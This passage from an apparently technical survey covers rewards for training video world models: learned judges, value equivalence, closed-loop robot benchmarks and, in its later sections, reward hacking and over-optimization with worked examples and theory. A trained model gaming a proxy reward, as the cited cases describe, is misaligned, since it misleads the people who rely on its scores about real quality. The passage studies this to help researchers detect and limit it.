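WorldReward led GPT-5.5 by 26 pairs on action following, 27 on motion and 11 on appearance, so its lead on appearance could easily be chance. On the small subset of art images, GPT-5.5 did better on motion, with 77.0 per cent against WorldReward's 65.6. VideoAlign's weak results suggest that a judge trained on short text-to-video clips doesn't transfer well to 12-second camera journeys.

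Most of WorldReward's advantage comes from its corrected labels. A judge trained on Gemini's original annotations averaged 68.7 per cent over the three dimensions, about the same as Gemini. The agent's revisions raised the average to 75.9 per cent, and human review then raised it to 77.3. Training on written reasoning also helped, since a judge trained on the verdicts alone reached only 72.5.

### Effect on HY-WorldPlay 1.5

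Wang and colleagues then used WorldReward to post-train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, the same model that WorldCompass had improved with a camera-path reward and HPSv3. They changed only the reward. For each group of candidate clips, the judge compares every clip with every other one. With $G$ candidates, clip $i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}_i}{G-1},$$

calculated separately for action following and visual quality. A group of 16, as in WorldCompass, requires 120 comparisons.

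The next table gives the share of correct actions according to a path-reconstruction network, with the HPSv3 score in brackets.

| Test | HY-WorldPlay 1.5 | WorldCompass | With WorldReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic actions, about 125 frames | 62.3% (1.96) | 68.6% (3.77) | 74.4% (3.92) |
| Basic actions, about 381 frames | 64.3% (1.90) | 76.6% (3.72) | 78.8% (3.94) |
| Combined actions, about 125 frames | 21.7% (−1.05) | 58.2% (0.42) | 60.0% (0.68) |
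| Combined actions, about 381 frames | 19.7% (−0.33) | 54.8% (0.73) | 56.4% (1.02) |

The WorldReward version's gains over WorldCompass are modest but consistent. It scores higher on HPSv3 in every test, even though WorldCompass trained directly on that metric, so the gains are unlikely to be an artefact of the new judge. People also preferred the new videos in the blind comparison reported earlier.

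### PhysCorr's two questions

PhysCorr's physics score has two parts. The first is the average similarity of neighbouring frames, computed from a vision network's features. For the second, a language model reads the prompt and writes two questions about mechanics, one harder than the other, and a small vision-language model answers them from the video. The video gets 0 points if the easier question is answered wrongly, 0.5 if only that question is answered correctly, and 1 if both are. PhysCorr fits the combined score to human ratings of physical plausibility for 3,000 videos.

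A frozen video gets the highest possible score for similarity between frames, so only the questions can penalise it. "Does the knife leave a cut in the meat?" would do so, but "Does the meat stay on the table?" would not. Wang and colleagues post-train a model by generating several videos for each of 108 prompts and applying direct preference optimization to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The overall quality score on VBench rose by only 0.3 per cent for each of two video models. VBench's score for the amount of movement rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other, so there was no general shift towards still videos. These scores measure general video quality, so they are weak evidence of better physics.

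### Higher scores and worse videos

Over-optimization is a form of reward hacking in which further training keeps raising a learned judge's score while the videos get worse. Liu and colleagues measured a clear case when they post-trained a text-to-video model by direct preference optimization, using VideoAlign to choose the better video in each pair. In one version, the penalty for departing from the original model shrank as the noise level $t$ rose, following $\beta(1-t)^2$, while the other version kept it constant. At $t=0.9$, where the video is still mostly noise, the shrinking penalty is only a hundredth of its full value. The first three columns show how often VideoAlign scored the new model's video above the original's.

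| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text agreement | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.2 |
| Shrinking penalty | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
| Constant penalty | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

With the shrinking penalty, the videos' VideoAlign scores rose for visual quality and smoothness of motion but fell sharply for following the prompt. The reward was the plain average of these three scores, so large gains on two could outweigh a loss on the third. The VBench score, which was not used in training, also fell. The constant penalty avoided this trade-off.

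Too much training still damaged the videos, and Liu and colleagues limited the damage by training only small added matrices instead of the whole network. They also warn that VideoAlign may keep giving high scores to videos that people find markedly worse. They attribute this to VideoAlign being differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the table above VideoAlign only ranked finished videos and training never used its gradient.

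Leaving a quality out of the reward can have the same effect. When Peng and colleagues post-trained with only the physics and embodiment scores, the combined score fell from 54.4 to 49.2. With only task completion and visual quality, it fell to 51.3. The qualities left out of the reward presumably got worse.

Loss of motion is another common symptom. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) reports that selecting videos only for temporal consistency or single-frame quality can reduce motion. It instead uses a weighted sum of several metrics, with weights chosen to match a vision-language model's ratings. This makes the reward less dependent on any one metric, but it also copies that model's biases into the reward.

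The nearly motionless videos from WorldCompass's quality-only training, described earlier, are another example. WorldReward's visual preference seems to have avoided this problem. When Wang and colleagues trained HY-WorldPlay 1.5 on that preference alone, the share of correct actions in long videos with combined commands rose from 19.7 to 27.8 per cent, and the HPSv3 score from −0.33 to 0.89. This is probably because the preference depends partly on whether the movement looks like a real change of viewpoint, so a nearly still clip can be ranked lower.

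A test for over-optimization is unreliable if the reward model also does the grading. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses VideoAlign to compare models, one of which was trained with VideoAlign as its reward, and therefore treats human ratings as the independent evidence. WorldReward's verdicts can also be checked against human ratings. In 200 comparisons between WorldCompass and the new model that WorldReward had helped to train, WorldReward favoured the new model's visual quality by 28.6 percentage points, and people favoured it by 23.7. On action following, the margins were nearly equal, at 4.9 points for WorldReward and 5.0 for people. WorldReward may therefore have overstated the visual improvement somewhat, but people saw most of it too.

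### How precisely a judge can assess physics

One objection to learned judges is that neither people nor vision-language models can judge physics precisely. The measured accuracies partly support this, since physics was HERO's weakest dimension and motion was the weakest for WorldReward, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. People may also disagree about close pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their annotators disagreed, so it is unclear how far 73 per cent is from the best possible result.

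A reward model that imitated human choices perfectly would still miss the physical errors that people miss. An object dropped from 1 metre lands after 0.45 seconds. With half the gravity it would take 0.64 seconds, and many viewers might not notice. VideoAlign cannot measure the difference because it receives only two frames per second. WorldReward receives three frames per action, each lasting about half a second, enough to recognise a turn but too few to time an impact.

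A measurement is the better reward for such quantities. But an object that sinks through the floor can satisfy the constant-acceleration rule of NewtonRewards, even though anyone can see that this is wrong. The rule also can't be used to assess the lamp that lights too early. People picked out the real video in nearly all of Motamed and colleagues' comparisons, so they are good at noticing that something is wrong even when they can't calculate the correct motion.

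A judge's random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose a judge identifies the better of two clips 73 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. In a group of 16, the best clip wins about 73 per cent of its 15 comparisons and the worst about 27 per cent, each with a random error of around 11 points, so the judge would rarely confuse the two. If the judge prefers a slow, graceful fall to a correct one, however, it makes the same mistake in all 15 comparisons, and post-training will make the generated falls slower.

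## Judging a world model by the decisions made with it

A robot that catches falling objects would close its hand too late if its world model had learned falls that were graceful but too slow. Counting catches would reveal the error even if every viewer and learned judge liked the videos. On this view, a world model is good if decisions made with it turn out well, and how its frames look matters only where it changes those decisions.

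### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this idea. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function $v$ assigns each state a number for how promising it is. The Bellman operator combines them with a model of the environment:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E_{A\sim\pi,\ S'\sim p}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\,\big].$$

In state $s$, the policy picks an action $A$. The action earns the task's own reward $r$, such as 1 for a finished job, and leads to a next state $S'$ with probabilities $p$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ gives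 the same results:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

The model may be wrong about everything else. Let $v$ be 1 if a cup is in the gripper and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that closing the gripper secures the cup 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 80 per cent passes the test and one that predicts 50 per cent fails, whether or not they reproduce the wallpaper correctly. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes being able to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as the point of the principle.

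The choice of acceptable models narrows as the list of uses grows, because adding a policy or function can only rule models out. A model that has to work for every policy and function must match the environment exactly. In an environment with three states, two actions and known rewards, two policies that always choose different actions and three linearly independent functions are enough to rule out everything but the true transition probabilities.

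### A misplaced cup

Suppose a robot pulls a tray towards itself and then has to grasp a small cup on it. A planner uses the predicted video of the pull to decide where to close the gripper. The frame is 256 by 320 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, and the cup covers 200 pixels.

One world model reproduces the background perfectly but draws the cup 8 centimetres too far to the left, which is more than the cup's width. The frame is wrong by 0.5 at the 200 pixels where the cup should be and at the 200 where the model drew it, so the MSE is 400 × 0.25 / 81,920. Another model puts the cup in the right place but gets the shadows and wood grain wrong, with an error of 0.1 at each of the other 81,720 pixels. The gripper tolerates a position error of up to 2 centimetres and lifts a correctly located cup nine times out of ten.

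| Predicted frame | MSE | PSNR | Grasp success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scenery, cup 8 cm off | 0.0012 | 29.1 dB | 0% |
| Poor scenery, cup in the right place | 0.0100 | 20.0 dB | 90% |

The useless prediction has about an eighth of the other's squared error. If both frames were candidates in the same GRPO group, training with a pixel reward would make the model more likely to generate the useless one.

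*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem with training a model to predict the next step and hoping that control will improve as a result. In its experiments, the likelihood of one-step predictions did not always correlate with performance on the task. A model that is less accurate overall can do better at a task if it is right at the point that decides the outcome and the more accurate model is wrong there.

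Limited capacity makes this worse. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model within a restricted class may fail the equivalence test even when another model in the class passes it. If a small network can learn the wood grain or the cup's position but not both, likelihood training might lead it to learn the grain.

Prediction error is still relevant. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls its relationship to decision quality highly nuanced and points out that learning from one-step transitions is theoretically optimal in Bayesian reinforcement learning, which tracks uncertainty about the model.

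Planning also turns rare errors into common ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), citing older research in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, note that planners steer towards situations where a model's predictions are too optimistic. Suppose that 20 candidate plans would all fail in reality, and that the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing success for each. The chance that at least one looks successful is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent, and the planner will then choose a plan that looks successful.

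### Closed-loop tests in World-in-World

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether video models help a simulated agent to act. The agent proposes several action sequences, and the world model generates a video for each. A scoring function $S$ then picks the plan

$$m^\star = \arg\max_m\ S\big(\hat{A}^{(m)}, \hat{O}^{(m)} \mid o, g\big),$$

where $\hat{A}^{(m)}$ is a sequence of actions, $\hat{O}^{(m)}$ the video predicted for it, $o$ the current view and $g$ the goal. The agent acts, receives a new view from the simulator and plans again. This makes the test closed-loop: a bad decision changes what the agent sees next. The benchmark has four tasks:

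- recognition, in which the agent has to identify an object that is largely hidden or visible only from an extreme angle (551 episodes);
- navigation to within half a metre of the place shown in a picture (144 episodes);
- answering a question about a home after exploring it (184 questions);
- manipulation with a robot arm (four tasks with 50 episodes each).

The researchers compared image generators, openly available video models and Runway's commercial Gen4. They also post-trained several of the video models on recordings of actions and the resulting views, made in rooms not used in the tests. The table shows a selection. In the first row, a vision-language model makes the decisions without a world model.

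| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Answer score | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| SVD, post-trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, post-trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | – |
| Wan2.2, large | 59.5% | 43.1% | 47.2 | – |
| Wan2.2, large, post-trained | 62.4% | 46.5% | 48.4 | – |
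| Runway Gen4 | 64.8% | – | – | – |

Every world model tested raised success in recognition by at least 5 percentage points. In manipulation, the best result was only four episodes in 200 above the baseline, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact and the movement of a robot arm are much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. The gain also depends on the robot controller. A weaker controller succeeded in 24.0 per cent of manipulation episodes alone and in 44.7 per cent with the post-trained SVD.

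For the recognition task, the researchers compared success with the videos' visual quality and controllability. They measured visual quality with networks trained to predict human ratings of images, and controllability as 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted view and the view that the same actions produced. Success rose with controllability, but good visual quality did not guarantee success, so they conclude that controllability matters more.

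However, this measure of controllability is a fidelity metric, so the result is evidence against rewarding attractive pictures, but not against rewarding closeness to a reference video that shows the effects of the same actions. LPIPS also falls when a model learns what the simulator's rooms look like. Post-training taught the models this as well as the effects of actions, and the comparison can't separate the two.

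The post-trained models in the table also had a different input, a panorama. With only a front view, the post-trained SVD scored 57.9 per cent in recognition, practically the same as the original, and 38.2 per cent in navigation, slightly below the original. Wan2.1 improved even with the front view, to 62.3 per cent in recognition and 48.6 per cent in navigation. Learning from actions therefore helped Wan2.1 a great deal, while SVD's gain came largely from the wider view.

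The post-trained SVD's success in recognition also rose with more planning, from 53.4 per cent with an average of 3 generated futures per episode to 61.0 per cent with 11. A slow world model may therefore lose some of its advantage in accuracy when time is limited, because the agent can generate fewer futures.

### WorldArena and its successor

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare perceptual quality with usefulness on robot tasks. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 16 video metrics into one score. Across models, this score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of controllers trained on generated videos, and 0.360 with the success of robots that took their actions directly from the predictions. The drop fits objective mismatch, but the two lower correlations are very uncertain because *WorldArena* tested only six models in each robot role.

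World models may be better at comparing controllers than at steering a robot. In *DreamDojo* (2026), success in the generated videos correlated with real success at 0.995, but only for one task, packing fruit into a bag. Shang and colleagues found a strong correlation for the world model Ctrl-World and a weaker one for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Both models made the controllers look more successful than they were. The ranking stays correct only if this error is similar for all controllers.

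*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added touch, real robots and reinforcement learning. In one test, a robot had to insert an HDMI plug using a world model that predicted camera images and touch-sensor readings. Genie Envisioner scored higher than Vidar on SSIM for touch (0.456 against 0.278) but never succeeded, while Vidar succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that neither PSNR nor SSIM reliably tracks control performance. On the plug task, their results support this only for SSIM, because PSNR ranked all three world models in the same order as their success rates. In the other task, lifting a bottle, all three failed every time, including the one with by far the best touch predictions.

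Success in a simulator isn't a dependable substitute for success in reality either. Across six models, the correlation between the two was only 0.35, and the robot never succeeded in 14 of the 24 real-world conditions. With ten real attempts per condition, these results are weak evidence of how the models rank, but they clearly show that real-world success rates were low.

### What a usefulness reward would need

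Rewarding a world model for its usefulness requires a policy that acts on its predictions, a set of tasks, a way to check success, and many rollouts.

The policy limits what the reward can measure. When Jin and colleagues gave their action network the true future frames instead of predicted ones, it completed 66 per cent of attempts at adjusting a bottle, compared with 32 per cent without any future frames. Even with a perfect world model, about a third of the attempts would therefore have failed, and a reward based on success would have penalized the video for the action network's mistakes.

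A simulator checks success by reading the exact position of the bottle. A generated video doesn't record that position, so the same check cannot score it directly. A learned judge could score the video, but it would bring back the errors that a test of usefulness is supposed to avoid. Carrying out the decision and observing the result is safer. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes RoboWM-Bench, a benchmark that does this by extracting actions from a generated video and executing them.

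Testing decisions by having a robot carry them out is slow. Suppose that post-training takes 200 steps, with 16 candidate videos per step, and that the robot tries the decision based on each video 20 times. That makes 64,000 attempts, or more than 44 days of continuous work at one minute each, and it covers only one starting situation per step. By comparison, the fidelity reward of Wu and colleagues needed only 40 GPU-hours for 200 steps. Even with 20 attempts per decision, the measured success rate has a random error of about 11 percentage points when success is near 50 per cent.

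The signal is also sparse. If a decision succeeds 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 single attempts has a 72 per cent chance of containing no success. All the rewards in such a group are 0, so GRPO learns nothing from it. When one attempt does succeed, the reward doesn't show which part of the video led to the success.

A usefulness reward would have its own form of reward hacking. If one way of pulling a drawer works 60 per cent of the time and another works 50 per cent, a model that always shows the first succeeding and the second failing still leads to the best choice, though both predictions are wrong. Someone using the model to decide whether the robot should try at all would overestimate the chance of success. Value equivalence is stricter, because it requires the right expected values as well as the right choice.

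### Training the model for success

None of the video experiments described so far trained the model for task success, but researchers have tried this in reinforcement learning. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) derived a single objective for the model and the policy. Improving either one raises a lower bound on the expected return, which is the total reward the policy is expected to collect. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard. This shows that the approach can work, but not that it would scale to a large video model.

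Other methods keep prediction as the objective but change the training examples or their weights. Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some examples more weight than others. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, generate additional training data suited to a planner that improves its actions by following the model's gradients. Both methods require less computation than rewarding every prediction by its consequences, but they depend on the designer's judgment of which examples matter.

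### Policies trained inside a world model

More often, the world model stays fixed while a policy learns inside it. *VLA-RFT* (2025) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its reward compares the video the world model generates from the policy's actions with a successful reference. Yu and colleagues report that it was tested on image prediction and task success, including under disturbed conditions. They caution that studies reporting both kinds of result only partly isolate the world model's contribution.

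The policy inherits the world model's errors. It could learn to close the gripper too early from imaginary grasps like those Wu and colleagues observed, and more training would strengthen this habit.

Jin and colleagues compared seven world models as environments for training a policy. They started with a policy trained on 1,000 successful demonstrations, trained it further with GRPO inside each model, and tested the resulting policies in the original simulator. The results below are for a learned visual reward.

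| Where the policy trained further | Clicking a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Original simulator | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Training a policy in a world model can therefore help even if the policy inherits the model's errors. Training in the best world models produced about two thirds of the improvement that training in the simulator did. The remaining gap isn't due only to errors in the generated videos, because the policy trained in the simulator also had the exact task reward. The smallest gains deserve little trust, because the researchers trained one policy per setting and reported its best result on the same episodes they used to select it. Training was also slow, taking 7.8 to 28.8 minutes per iteration on two GPUs.

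New recordings can correct a world model as the policy changes. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real practice with generated experience and keeps adapting the world model to the robot's latest attempts. On five real tasks, its average success rate was 82 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the HIL-SERL method. The world model still learns by prediction, but from situations that the current policy reaches.

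### The next task

A model fitted to one task may fail on the next. The model with poor scenery was the better one for grasping the cup, but if the robot has to wipe a coffee stain off the tray, the stain is part of the scenery that the model gets wrong. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly describes objective mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but critical to address when the environment changes.

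A larger set of tasks reduces this risk, but it means the model can no longer ignore details. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that no single score can suit every use, and that researchers should declare which decisions a model is meant to support. This advice is practical for a factory robot with ten known jobs, but harder to follow for a general model whose users will think of new tasks later.

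### Predicting features instead of pixels

Another way to avoid spending capacity on wood grain is to stop predicting pixels. The video network V-JEPA learns to predict features of hidden parts of a video. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L = \big\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where the encoder $E$ turns the visible part $x$ into features, the predictor $P$ estimates the features of the hidden part $y$, and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. This loss has a degenerate solution of its own, in which every video gets the same features and the error is zero. The slowly updated copy, through which no gradient flows, helps to prevent it.

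*Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from infant research. The method compares a model's prediction error on possible and impossible versions of an event, such as an object that passes behind a screen and then reappears or vanishes. V-JEPA distinguished the two versions well above chance, while the pixel-predicting and multimodal language models it was compared with performed close to chance. This suggests that learned features can capture object permanence and shape without the model generating realistic frames, but noticing an impossible event is easier than predicting what a particular action will do.

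A high score on features learned without a task also doesn't guarantee that a world model is useful for making decisions. *WorldArena 2.0* includes a similarity score based on V-JEPA features. CogVideoX scored highest on the simulated robot videos, at 0.94, and succeeded in 8 and 16 per cent of attempts when its predictions steered the robot. Genie Envisioner scored 0.33 but succeeded slightly more often, in 10 and 20 per cent of attempts. Like FVD, this score does not depend on which video belongs to which instruction.

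Small visual details can also affect whether an agent succeeds at a task, as *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) argues. The paper introduces DIAMOND, a diffusion model of Atari games in which a game-playing agent trains. An older model, IRIS, represents each frame with a small number of tokens. In the frames it generated for Asterix, an enemy sometimes changed into a reward and back. The two look similar and cover few pixels, but the agent has to avoid one and collect the other.

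DIAMOND kept such details more consistent, and its agents reached an average score of 1.46 on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 1.05 for IRIS. The two systems also differ in other ways, so visual detail may not have caused the whole gain. The Asterix example still shows how a feature predictor could fail. If its features omit the difference between enemy and reward, no planner that relies on them can recover it.

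## Why a reward for generated video is hard to specify

Having a robot act on every prediction takes too long, so designers usually train on a proxy, a computable score that stands in for the quality they care about. Li and colleagues note that reliable supervision for what happens over time is scarce and expensive, which makes video developers especially dependent on proxies. The gap between proxy and quality has produced darkened frames in Minecraft, vanishing objects, frozen videos and over-optimized judges. Research on language models and image generators suggests that these failures share causes.

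### Many videos, few scores

A reward reduces a whole video to one number, so very different videos can receive the same reward. This is harmless if the videos are equally good, but a good video can also receive the same reward as a bad one. RLIR, for example, scores a Minecraft video by its number of correct actions, so a video with 15 actions can receive only 16 different rewards, for 0 to 15 correct actions.

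Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with images. They assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same prompt, but only one had structural faults, such as distorted shapes.

| Reward | Faultless image scores higher | Tie | Faulty image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
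| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM, a judge of how well image and prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS, a predictor of human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward, another preference predictor | 133 | 7 | 62 |

GRPO gives tied outputs the same advantage, so a tie neither encourages nor discourages the fault. If a distorted tennis racket is slightly easier to detect than a correct one, the distortion can spread without penalty. HPS never produced a tie, but it preferred the faulty image almost half the time. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator with the first three rewards, structural faults appeared with each. HPS also made the colours too vivid, while the other two led to simpler scenes built around single objects. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, reports that several of these models also give many samples identical scores.

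### The exceptions that training finds

A reward can rank nearly all of a model's videos correctly and still fail, because training makes the high-scoring exceptions more common. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities $p$ have moved from the original ones, $p_0$. Training then maximizes

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

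where $r(x)$ is the reward of video $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)} .$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Under $p^*$, each video's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalized.

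Suppose a model generates three kinds of videos of a drawer. Good videos show the drawer opening properly, and their reward and true quality are both 1. Ordinary videos have a reward and true quality of 0. In a few exploiting videos, the drawer front flickers in a way that the reward function scores as a superb opening, so they get a reward of 3 even though their true quality is −1.

| | Original model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
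|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good films | 30.0% | 53.1% | 66.8% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary films | 69.9% | 45.6% | 21.1% | 0.4% |
| Exploiting films | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12.2% | 90.5% |
| Average reward | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 2.81 |
| Average true quality | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.55 | −0.81 |

On the original model's films, this reward correlates at 0.96 with true quality and correctly ranks 99.5 per cent of pairs that differ in quality. A designer who inspected 200 films would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing none that exploits the reward.

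*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same optimum to compare two samples. At that optimum, the ratio of their probabilities is the original ratio times $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. In the example, films that exploit the reward start out 300 times rarer than good ones, but they become equally common once $\beta$ falls to about 0.35. The penalty affects rare exploits and rare masterpieces in the same way, so a high $\beta$ would hold back the films with a reward of 3 just as much if they really were superb.

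*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy correlates with true quality on the original model's behaviour, but the optimized model has lower true quality than the original. The model at $\beta = 0.25$ meets this definition, but the model at $\beta = 0.5$ does not, even though an eighth of its films are exploits.

### When an imperfect reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when no such reversal is possible. They call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

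$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy reached by a small enough change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is constant across the set. This is because the expected total reward is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action in that state. Unless the two sets of weights point the same way, some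 small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because that set still contains an open set.

Useful simplifications of a reward exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can choose rooms at random, even the first proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic every day averages 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

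A video model would meet the theorem's conditions if it could freely adjust the probability of each video in a finite list. The theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their probabilities all depend on the same weights and can't be adjusted independently. Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

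### Measured over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons it labelled. When they optimized the language model against a small reward model, the score given by the large one rose at first and later fell.

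With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with up to 60,000 answers. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The curves come from language models and an artificial standard of truth, so their exact shape may not carry over to video.

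Image generators can earn a high reward without producing what the user wants. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DDPO method, reports two examples. When the reward favored large file sizes after compression, the model eventually produced pure noise, which is hard to compress. In another test, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The image generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, and one image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

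*CoRe* (2026) reports the same divergence between score and quality in video. Training for 1,000 steps against a fixed reward model raised the reward from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The videos also became less varied. By step 500, the reward model was scoring generated videos above real ones.

Training can reduce movement in generated video even when the reward is meant to improve motion. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports that training on VideoAlign's motion-quality score raised the score but reduced movement. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), training cut motion by 61 per cent on clips with genuine movement, while a measure of how well the video matched its text improved.

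### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy alone doesn't make a reward useful for training. Suppose a model generates a better film with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a worse one otherwise, and training adjusts $\theta$. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}).$$

At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.25 when the reward separates the films by 1, and 0.0025 when it separates them by 0.01. Over many such pairs, a reward with the wider gap could rank one pair in five incorrectly and still produce 60 times as much net progress as a perfectly accurate reward with the narrower gap.

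Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time a language model needs for a given improvement has a lower bound, which grows as the variance of the reward over the model's own outputs shrinks. They also trained a language model with several rewards. Five imperfect reward models ranked between 58.7 and 66.0 per cent of pairs of its outputs correctly, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Another reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, and true quality rose significantly more slowly with it. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.940. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was built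 to demonstrate the effect of low variance.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall.

GRPO's normalization makes small differences between rewards less of a problem, but it can't separate exact ties. A video judge therefore needs testing on videos from the model it will train. Razin and colleagues tested a reward model that had not been trained on the language model's own outputs. It judged 76.2 per cent of pairs from other sources correctly, but only 58.7 per cent of pairs from the language model itself.

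### How weights trade one quality for another

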